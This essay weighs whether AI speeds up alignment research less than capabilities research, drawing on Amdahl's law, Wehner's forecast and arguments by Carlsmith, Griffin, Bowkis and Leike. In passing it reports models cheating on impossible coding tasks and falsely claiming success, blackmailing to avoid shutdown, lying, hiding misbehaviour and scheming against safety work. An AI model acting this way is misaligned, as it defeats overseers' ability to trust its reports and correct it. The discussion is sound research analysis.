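# Does AI speed up novel research less than routine work, and would alignment research fall behind?

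## What the question asks, and the ideas needed to answer it

Uplift is how much more people get done, or how much faster they do it, with AI than without it. It varies widely between kinds of work. An AI agent may write a routine function for a programmer in a minute but give little help in deciding which function is worth writing. Some researchers suspect that uplift is smaller when work is new or hard to check. If they are right, alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, may speed up less than research on making them more powerful, because more of it is new or hard to check.

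AI companies already use their own models to build the next ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the effect of this practice at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much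 of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" when capabilities progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. While METR's study was under way, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow its work on capabilities so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

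### Why the order matters

A method for making an AI system safe has to be ready before the system is in use. If AI speeds up building new systems before it speeds up safety research, safety researchers have less calendar time for each system.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast of which research areas AI will speed up first, illustrates this with two hypothetical futures. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't greatly speed up alignment research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities researchers would make about twenty years of progress at today's rate, while alignment researchers would make little more than two. In the other future, AI speeds up alignment research in 2030 and capabilities research only in 2032, by which time researchers have solved key problems in alignment. The figure of ten is arbitrary,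 as noted in the forecast, and the important thing is how much progress each field has made by the time it matters. The order would matter less if an advance in AI sped up every field at nearly the same time.

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes the same problem using a capability frontier, which is how capable the best systems are, and a safety range, which is how capable a system people can handle safely. Developers must either widen the safety range fast enough or hold back the frontier. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers the case where plentiful AI labour advances the frontier while slow, scarce humans still do the safety work. Carlsmith expects the humans to run out of time unless little safety work turns out to be needed or developers show a good deal of restraint.

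AI companies' plans also depend on the answer. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) describes using AI to boost safety research as the AI labs' main alignment strategy. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly says that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, if safety research is to keep pace. This strategy can fail even if AI greatly helps alignment researchers, because it may help capabilities researchers more.

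### The two fields and where they overlap

Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, cheaper or faster. It includes improving algorithms for pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text), developing methods for post-training (the later phases, which shape the model's skills and behavior), producing training data, and building the software that lets a model act as an agent.

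Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to tell whether they do. It includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise work they could not judge unaided. "Safety research" is a broader term that also covers, for instance, tests for dangerous capabilities. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) divides alignment work into empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical research is the most obvious fit for present AI, so a single figure for uplift in "alignment" would average over very different jobs.

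Alignment and capabilities research overlap. Evaluations belong to both, since safety researchers measure capabilities when they test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. The two also share training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised post-training that reduces faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model and checked its score. An agent trying to improve a model's programming score would do the same. Carlsmith notes that scalable oversight is central to capabilities research too, because a company cannot train a model well on work that nobody can judge.

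Because the two fields overlap, some uplift comes to both at once. Any difference in uplift between them must come from work they don't share, or from doing the same kinds of work in different proportions.

### Three kinds of novelty

People who say that AI is worse at "novel" work can mean at least three things by it.

Work can be new to the person doing it but routine for an AI model. For example, a biologist who has never programmed may need a script that merges two spreadsheets. Thousands of people have published such scripts, so the model's training data contains many examples.

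Work is rare in training data if its kind seldom appears in the text and code a model learned from. Such work can still be routine. For example, an engineer may have spent ten years maintaining software in a programming language that one company invented and never published. The model's training data may contain no code in that language, but fixing another bug is routine for the engineer and requires no idea that would be new to the engineer's colleagues.

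Work may also be new to the world, meaning it needs an idea or result that nobody has yet produced. Such work can still be of a kind that is familiar to the person doing it and common in the training data. For example, a mathematician who has written a dozen papers on one well-studied problem might slightly improve a known bound using standard textbook methods.

A task can have all of these properties at once, as when a newcomer to alignment research tries to define a form of deception that nobody has described. But the properties have different consequences. Uplift might even be higher when a task is new to the person, since the tool supplies what the person lacks. If AI struggles because similar work is rare in the data, then more documents, or better instructions given with the task, should help. Neither would help much if AI struggles because nobody has had the idea yet.

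Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these senses of novelty. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, defines novelty as the fraction of decisions in a task where the AI cannot reliably predict what the person wants. This is closest to rarity in training data, but it also counts private preferences that no published text would reveal. Liang therefore classes a set of programming tasks as novel even though they were not new to the experienced developers who did them, who had worked in their own repositories for five years on average.

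### Checkable and fuzzy tasks

Separately, tasks differ in how easily people can check their results. A task is checkable if people can test its result reliably and with little effort, for example by running code or a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "crisp" and adds that experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about it.

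Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people. Nearly everyone can see whether there is a bus in a photograph, even though hardly anyone can write down a rule for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what they call "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically wrong, so asking more people does not remove the error.

A task can be novel, fuzzy (hard to check), both, or neither. Liang's examples include a routine bug fix, which is familiar and easy to check, and a new algorithm that comes with a set of tests, which is novel but also easy to check. A standard report is familiar but fuzzy, because someone has to read it to know whether it is good. Frontier research is often both novel and fuzzy, so when AI does badly at research, either property could be the cause.

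Real projects also mix the two kinds of task more than the labels suggest. In automated red-teaming, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Bowkis and colleagues point out that somebody must first decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did, even though the work looks checkable because it ends in a count of failures.

### The limit on total speedup

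Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. Let n be the share of that time that goes on work AI does not speed up, whatever the reason, and suppose that AI makes the rest k times faster. The first part still takes n. The rest used to take 1 − n and now takes (1 − n)/k. The whole project therefore takes n + (1 − n)/k, and the total speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / (n + (1 − n)/k)

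This is Amdahl's law, which computer architects use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors when part of it must run in sequence. Liang applies it to AI, with the novel share of the work in place of the sequential part.

The figures in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. An alignment project and a capabilities project each take 100 days without AI. AI does not speed up 40 days of the alignment project (n = 0.4) or 20 days of the capabilities project (n = 0.2). If it makes the rest of the work ten times faster, the alignment project takes 40 + 6 = 46 days, a speedup of about 2.2, and the capabilities project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6. If whole fields behaved like these projects, capabilities researchers would do ten years of work in 2.8 years, and alignment researchers would do about six years of work in the same time.

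| Speedup of the rest (k) | Alignment, n = 0.4 | Capabilities, n = 0.2 | Capabilities speedup divided by alignment speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 3.57 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 4.81 | 1.95 |
| Unlimited | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

As k grows, the time for the accelerated work approaches zero and only n remains, so S can never exceed 1/n, which is 2.5 for the alignment project and 5 for the capabilities project. Raising k speeds up both projects but widens the gap between them, as the last column shows. Even if the alignment team had an infinitely fast tool and the capabilities team kept the tenfold one, S would be 2.5 for alignment and 3.6 for capabilities. Halving the alignment project's n to 0.2 would help it far more, raising its S to 3.6 with the ordinary tenfold tool.

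A better model may do both, by taking over some of the work that its predecessor could not do. That would lower n in the formula, and people disagree largely about how far n falls as models improve. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking AI output and waiting for computing power, and it assumes that they keep doing the same work in the same way, which they may not. For example, *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, suggests making up for weak research taste (judgment about which ideas to pursue, how to test them and what the results mean) by letting models try many things and filtering the findings afterwards.

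According to the same essay, decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. If that fraction were 5%, and AI sped up everything else tenfold, the overall speedup would be 6.9, far above the invented 2.2. But counting hours may miss the judgment that researchers use while they write code or choose what to plot, and an agent that takes over the coding also makes those choices.

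### What the evidence has to settle

Nobody has measured n for either field, so the evidence is indirect. Trials comparing software developers with and without AI show how much AI actually helps them, and whether it helps less on unfamiliar work. Tests on rarely used programming languages and other poorly documented subjects show whether AI performs worse when data is scarce, which matters because alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from. Mathematics helps separate how new a problem is from how hard its answer is to check, because a proof can be new and still be checked mechanically. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give AI agents alignment problems to solve, but most of these problems come with a score, and much of the dispute is about problems without one.

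## The case that alignment research will be sped up less

People who expect alignment research to fall behind mostly argue that its progress is harder to measure. A capabilities researcher can usually measure whether an idea made a model better, and an AI agent can use the same measurement to improve its own attempts. Alignment researchers often have no measurement they trust as much. Some also argue that alignment research needs more insight and less engineering than capabilities research, that companies have less reason to automate it, and that a misaligned AI would have more reason to sabotage it.

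### A forecast for ten research areas

Jan Wehner weighed these arguments in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, which asks in what order areas of AI research will become ten times faster than today. Wehner compared five areas of safety research with five of capabilities research. The safety areas are interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and AI control, which develops ways to get useful work from a possibly misaligned model without letting it do harm. The capabilities areas are pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and the efficiency of training and running models.

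Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means the factor makes the area easiest for AI to speed up. An area scores well if its tasks are short, if they need engineering more than insight, if a model can learn from plenty of published papers and code, and if researchers can easily tell success from failure. It also scores well if progress depends more on labour than on computing power, since AI adds labour. The last two factors are how little an AI could damage the work by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and how much AI companies want to automate the area.

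The scores are opinions, which Wehner formed by skimming a sample of papers from each area and reading AI-written reports on researchers' daily work. For data availability, Wehner also looked at how many papers Google Scholar lists, and for insight had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate ten papers per area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then gave their own ratings. Each final score is a weighted average of the two sets, with Wehner's ratings counting for five-eighths.

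Capabilities research scores 6.45 on the weighted average of all seven factors, and safety research scores 5.21. Agent scaffolding scores highest at 7.35 and alignment theory lowest at 4.04, but the two fields overlap in the middle. Pre-training algorithms score only 5.37, below interpretability, AI control and dangerous-capability evaluations, because Wehner thinks progress on them depends heavily on computing power.

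Anyone can work out from Wehner's scores how much each factor contributes to the gap of 1.24 points:

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Low risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
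| Data availability | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| All factors | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Each figure in the last column is the difference between the two averages, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by 8.6, the sum of the weights. For feedback, this is (7.50 − 3.43) × 2.5 / 8.6 = 1.18.

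Wehner gives feedback and computing power equal weight, and the two nearly cancel out. He thinks capabilities researchers get much clearer signs of success, but a shortage of computing power holds them back more, so extra AI labour helps them less. Carlsmith agrees that alignment experiments often need much less computing power. That could change if ordinary pre-training produced scheming models, because researchers would then have to test different ways of pre-training, which is expensive.

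The order of the two fields reverses only if the weight on computing power rises from 2.5 to about 5.4 with the other weights unchanged, which would make computing power count more than twice as much as feedback. But without the feedback factor the gap would be only 0.08, so the forecast depends heavily on Wehner being right about feedback. Data availability adds little to the gap because Wehner gave it a weight of 0.2. The fields' scores on it are far apart, so a higher weight would widen the gap.

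Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The result is sensitive to the weights, which Wehner is quite unsure of. The model leaves out how far researchers can split work among many agents, where humans hold up the process, the effects of partial automation, and whether people would move from one area to another. It also doesn't account for problems getting harder as the easy ones run out. Wehner thinks the order would be about the same for any speedup between twofold and thirtyfold, but nobody can convert 1.24 points into a ratio of speedups or a number of years.

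Readers of the forecast challenged individual scores. One commenter argued that AI systems about as able as humans may well not scheme, in which case alignment research could do as well as capabilities research. Wehner had already halved the weight on scheming for this reason, and replied that removing the factor would not change the conclusion. Removing it would lower the gap to 0.94.

The same commenter doubted that capabilities researchers will keep their good feedback. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, researchers must test its successor on still longer tasks, so results arrive slowly. They would have to find faster substitutes. Pre-training researchers can already measure how well a model predicts text, and efficiency researchers can hold the model's abilities constant and measure only cost. Researchers working on post-training and scaffolding have neither option. Still,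 for worse feedback alone to close the gap, the average feedback score for capabilities research would have to fall from 7.5 to about 3.2, slightly below that of safety research.

Direct measurements could replace much of this guesswork, but few exist. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, found it unclear whether AI had raised productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams. They recommended that AI companies track the difference, starting with staff surveys and separate tests of how well AI does each kind of research.

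### How people can tell that research is good

Good feedback helps developers get better work from a model. They can train the model on it directly or, without training, try different ways of using the model and keep what works. If the feedback is poor, Carlsmith expects the model to exploit its evaluators' biases or cheat in ways that score well. Sometimes the evaluators won't know how to judge its output.

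Carlsmith sorts research into three grades by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear, quantitative measure improved. The standard example is pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its results and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists keep testing their answers by experiment and have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science too, because people are good at checking proofs even without a computer.

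People can't settle conceptual research by experiment or proof, at least not by the time somebody has to judge it, so they form a view by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last for generations. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can check it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

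Capabilities research is largely number-go-up work, with some normal science. Alignment research includes all three grades. Reducing how often a model flatters users is number-go-up work. Normal science includes experiments such as the one in which Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. But alignment researchers also have to do conceptual work, such as identifying threats that no existing model poses, criticising methods that nobody can test yet, and combining the evidence into an argument that a system is safe. Carlsmith worries most about automating this conceptual work.

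Cotton-Barratt made a similar distinction in November 2026, between experimental and conceptual work. Automating alignment experiments takes much the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects both to be automated at around the same time and sees little need to speed up the alignment side. Conceptual work is harder to automate because researchers lack a verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual work, although today's researchers do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. On this view, only conceptual alignment research falls behind, but the experiments depend on it, because agents that are good at raising a score still need somebody to choose the right score.

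The more conceptual work alignment needs, the more serious the lag would be. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith assumes that making superintelligence safe will take a good deal of it.

The line between normal science and conceptual research may be blurry. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave the example of two published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical, about ten milliseconds and about one. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures, and the conflict is resolved only when somebody realises that one team was measuring something else. Carlsmith answered that if an AI suggested this explanation, biologists could test it.

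The commenter still objected that a person can usually confirm a flaw an AI names in a paper, but has no way to check an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that capabilities researchers have this problem too, since an AI asked for a better model architecture might overlook the best one, and its users would test only the ones it proposed. The parallel is fair, but missing a hole in a safety argument may lead a company to release a dangerous model, whereas missing a good architecture only leaves it with a less efficient one.

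### Taste and creativity in capabilities research

*Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, an essay against the plan of using AI systems to align their successors, predicts that AI systems will get good at capabilities research before alignment research, as humans have. It argues that many people have proved good at capabilities work, such as speeding up software, assembling datasets and building training environments, and that progress there has been rapid, while human progress on interpretability, theories of agency and stopping prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) seems much more limited. AI has already helped to design chips and speed up matrix multiplication. The comparison with human researchers is suggestive, but capabilities research has also had far more money and people, so its faster progress is weak evidence that it is easier.

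A commenter on Wehner's forecast objected that it implicitly assumes capabilities progress needs little taste or creativity. As counterexamples, the commenter cited the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and OpenAI's experiments in scaling it up, which together made a new range of abilities possible. All five of Wehner's capabilities areas are ways to improve the kind of model that this work produced.

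Wehner accepted much of this. The forecast was mostly about the current kind of language model, and Wehner thinks it will be significantly less relevant if the most capable AI comes from a different approach. Wehner was also not confident in the scores that rated most safety areas as needing more insight. Carlsmith, too, says capabilities research takes creativity, research taste and skill in interpreting data.

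If the objection is entirely right and both fields need the same amount of insight, Wehner's gap shrinks from 1.24 to 0.86. A gap remains because the objection doesn't affect the scores for feedback. Inventing a new architecture may take rare talent, but researchers can test one by training a small model with it and comparing the results with those of the old design. An AI that proposes a hundred architectures can therefore be useful even if ninety-nine are bad. Generating many ideas is less useful when good ones are harder to recognise.

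### Tests that nobody can safely run

Alignment researchers could try to catch up by building better measures. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives a reason this may only partly work. Griffin wrote it for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, mainly to collect arguments that others had already made.

Griffin claims that alignment researchers face a much worse trade-off between directness and safety than researchers in other fields do. The most direct way to find out whether something works is to use it, which can be dangerous. Doctors who test a new drug by giving it to a patient learn a lot, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug in a petri dish harms nobody, though it may not predict what the drug does in a person.

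Griffin's example on the capabilities side is an AI trained to make money. Its developers could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company. Each step brings the reward closer to what they want and adds some financial and legal risk, but an irresponsible company could try even the last step several times and learn from the results.

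Fuzzy tasks fit into this scheme too. Nobody can easily score a document on company culture, but if it is good, the company may make more money. Similarly, an AI may propose a research idea that nobody knows how to judge, but the idea eventually either improves a benchmark score or doesn't. This feedback may be slow and weak, but Griffin regards that as a problem for both alignment and capabilities research, and so not much of a reason to expect one to lag. Griffin accepts that automating capabilities research may well produce a misaligned system, but argues that the danger doesn't come from collecting the feedback.

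The equivalent test for alignment would be to give a superintelligent system real power and see whether it turned against people. If it did, people might not survive to correct the mistake. Researchers therefore have to use indirect measures, and Griffin doubts some of those too. For example, training an AI to produce alignment research that human evaluators approve of may only teach it to win approval. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems sometimes try to hide misbehaviour, so a falling rate of observed misbehaviour might mean that a model has become either safer or better at hiding.

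A commenter on Carlsmith's essay extended the comparison to whole industries. The commenter argued that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue, and later perhaps by world production of chips and electricity, while people can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinion. Capabilities researchers can also try again after nearly any failure. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith called this very possible.

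Griffin says the argument depends on how much experiments on today's models reveal about systems more capable than any human, and on how smoothly capabilities will grow. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can make their mistakes on models too weak to do great damage, and what they learn will probably still apply to the next one. After a sudden jump, they would be relying on results from much weaker models. One commenter on Griffin's note was encouraged that progress so far has been fast but continuous.

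Another reader's objection, which is harder to answer, is that people also struggle to do alignment research without a measurable goal. If the lack of safe tests slows people as much as AI agents, it makes alignment harder without making AI less useful for it. Griffin's argument therefore supports lower uplift only if the lack of tests slows agents more. It plausibly does, since developers increasingly improve agents by training them on tasks with checkable results.

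### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues give more reasons why AI agents might do worse than people here. They imagine successive generations of AI agents, each of which works with human researchers on how to align the next. This work produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy that agent and use it to help align its successor.

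Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens if the agents in such a programme are not scheming and the research looks convincing, but the conclusion is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the programme or that nobody finds a way to align the next model.

They worry especially about two tasks in a safety assessment, because human judgment about both is unreliable. The first is deciding how much a proxy, such as a score on an honesty test, reveals about how the model will behave once deployed. The second is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related. For example, ten papers might conclude that a model is not scheming while all assuming the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do.

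A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose people initially put the chance that a model is scheming at 50%, and the model then passes ten tests, each from a different paper. An honest model always passes. The assumption behind each test has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming model passes half the time if the assumption is right and every time if it is wrong. If each paper relies on a separate assumption, a scheming model passes any one test with probability 0.55 and all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.25%. If all ten papers share a single assumption, a scheming model passes all ten tests with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.10, and the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 9%. A reader who treats the shared assumption as ten separate ones will therefore underestimate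 the risk by a factor of more than thirty, even if the 10% doubt is stated in every paper.

Human scientists make mistakes of judgment too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then relativity forced them to give it up. Sciences recover from such mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues cite Griffin's argument that alignment researchers can't count on this, because the mistake may be exposed only when a misaligned system is deployed.

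They also think that errors in AI-written research will be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so agreement among ten agents may provide little more evidence than one agent's conclusion. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers will feel pressed to hurry. Eventually the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

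AI models already show some of the behavior behind these worries. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by AI companies on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models have since had successors, and the testers caught the cheating because they knew the tasks were impossible. The tests therefore show that models will pass off bad work as good, but not how often reviewers would miss it. Nobody has yet compared undetected errors in AI-written and human alignment research, and this would be hard to do because the errors are undetected.

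Chen and colleagues, whose agents devised training to reduce faults such as deception, accept the distinction. They studied only faults that public benchmarks can measure, so that they could judge whether a method worked by its score instead of relying on fallible human judgment. A person still has to judge how well the benchmark reflects a model's behavior in use.

### Fast research and misleading research

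Bowkis and colleagues describe research that misleads people, whereas most of the case so far has been about pace. Such research might be produced very quickly. If agents write ten times as many papers and the resulting safety assessment is wrong, a count of papers or experiments would show a tenfold speedup, but developers would know no more than before about whether their next model is safe. They might be worse off, because a company that knows it has failed to find a solution can hold its model back, but it would have no reason to if it had a convincing but mistaken assessment.

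Griffin makes a similar reservation in a footnote, writing that "as fast as" is not quite the right phrase for comparing the two fields. The fields have no common unit of progress, and one may need far more research than the other.

If agents' work needs careful review, skilled people have to spend time on it, and that time counts toward n, the share of the old working time that AI does not reduce. A commenter on *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* considered this the strongest argument against the plan. Researchers would have to judge the agents' work to train them and again before relying on it, and they would often disagree. The commenter had found that language models helping with proofs made mistakes so hard to spot that they often seemed to slow the work down, and guessed that the overall speedup would probably not exceed a factor of three. By Amdahl's law, a limit of three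 means that checking and other work that AI doesn't speed up take a third as long as all the research used to take. Another reader of the essay expected better tools to shorten the checking, such as probes that read a model's internal activity for signs that it is making something up.

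## The case that alignment research will keep pace or gain more

People who expect alignment research to keep up usually accept that parts of it are hard to check. They think AI can speed up most of the rest, and that capabilities researchers also face delays because their experiments need so much computing power.

### Leike's argument that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Early in 2025 Leike had been nervous because AI companies were expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Among the resulting models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests and OpenAI's o3 often lied. One fear was that more of this training would teach models to pursue goals of their own and hide them.

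By Anthropic's measurements, the opposite happened. In the company's automated audits, one model uses a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, to try to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, and a third model judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

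Simple remedies were often enough. For example, some models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added a modest amount of training material aimed at such behavior, and the measured rate of blackmail was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward.

Leike thinks the models' ability to recognise tests played only a minor part in their scores. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The finished model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. If its scores had depended mainly on spotting tests, they should have got worse.

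Leike doesn't think anyone knows how to align a superintelligence. Many current methods depend on people understanding what models do, which they still can with today's models. But Leike argues that people can leave the problem to a model, provided it is as good as they are at alignment research and they trust it more than themselves to do it well. They could follow the model's work because it would be in their own field. If people could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, so could the model.

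A reader of the essay asked whether developers were only treating the symptoms of misalignment. Leike replied that auditing alone would not be convincing, but that other evidence agreed with it, including interpretability tools, researchers' own investigations and use by millions of people. Later evidence is less reassuring about the plan's main assumption. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that by September 2026, recent generations of AI systems had become harder to oversee.

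### What AI speeds up without having good ideas

Alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He still expects a large gain, because having ideas takes up little of a researcher's day. Most of the day goes to writing code, producing data, training and testing models, and reading what they wrote. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all the research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and doing most of the reading. It can do this work on ideas that come from people.

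Faster experiments also make good taste less necessary. Suppose a researcher has ten plausible ideas, of which one works, and needs ten days to test each. With perfect taste, the researcher picks the right idea first and finishes in 10 days. With no taste, the researcher tests the ideas in random order and needs 55 days on average. If AI cuts each test to one day, the researcher with no taste needs only 5.5 days on average, less than the researcher with perfect taste needs without AI. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each test reliably shows whether an idea works.

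Leike names several areas of alignment research where people can measure progress. One is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. Researchers measure how much of the gap between the two models the training closes. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could score 80% with perfect supervision, a strong model that reaches 75% has closed three-quarters of the gap. For AI control, researchers can count how often automated red-teaming defeats a safeguard. Where no measure exists, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and revising it whenever agents find a way to cheat.

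One reader doubted that the size of the gap captures the hard part of the problem, and another argued that all research, including the coding, requires fuzzy judgment. Leike replied that most of these small judgments arguably don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time. If agents keep making the same mistake, people can change the agents' instructions. But Leike also called fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

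The gain seems to have been modest when Opus 4.5 came out. In an informal poll at the time, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If that was the most they would give up, 75 to 90 people with the tools were worth 100 without them, an uplift of 1.1 to 1.3. The tools have improved a great deal since. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though it gave readers of Chan, Winter and colleagues no information about its alignment team in particular.

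Capabilities researchers write code and run experiments too, so they benefit from the same tools. Leike's argument therefore gives a reason to expect alignment research to speed up, but no reason to expect it to speed up more than capabilities research.

### Waiting for computing power

Alignment research might gain more from AI than capabilities research because it often needs less computing power. An AI agent can write the code for a training experiment in minutes, but the experiment takes as long to run as if a person had written the code. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Alignment researchers can often use small models, or study a finished model without retraining it. This is why safety research scored so much better than capabilities research on its need for computing power in Wehner's forecast.

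In the invented example from the start, AI could not speed up 40 of the alignment project's 100 days or 20 of the capabilities project's. If the capabilities team spends another 30 of its 100 days waiting for experiments to run, AI can speed up only the remaining 50. If AI does that work ten times faster, the capabilities project takes 20 + 30 + 5 = 55 days, a speedup of about 1.8, compared with about 2.2 for the alignment project.

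| Project (days, with AI ten times faster at the rest) | Work AI does not speed up | Waiting | Work AI speeds up | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 40 | 0 | 6 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Capabilities, no waiting | 20 | 0 | 8 | 28 | 3.6 |
| Capabilities, 30 days of waiting | 20 | 30 | 5 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Capabilities, waiting cut to 21 days | 20 | 21 | 5 | 46 | 2.2 |
| Capabilities, waiting cut to 15 days | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 | 2.5 |

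Better AI doesn't remove the delay. Even with an infinitely fast tool, the capabilities project would take 50 days and the alignment project 40. But which field would move faster depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the alignment team also spent 10 of its 100 days waiting for experiments instead of doing work that AI speeds up, the two projects would take equally long.

### Whether labour can stretch computing power

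The main counterargument, illustrated in the last two rows of the table, is that more labour would shorten the waiting in capabilities research. Agents could design experiments more carefully, drop unpromising ones, try ideas on small models first and make the code run faster. In the example, capabilities research would catch up if agents cut the waiting by only 30%, and would be ahead again if they halved it.

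In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power in AI research. They used estimates of staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should then buy much more computing power per researcher.

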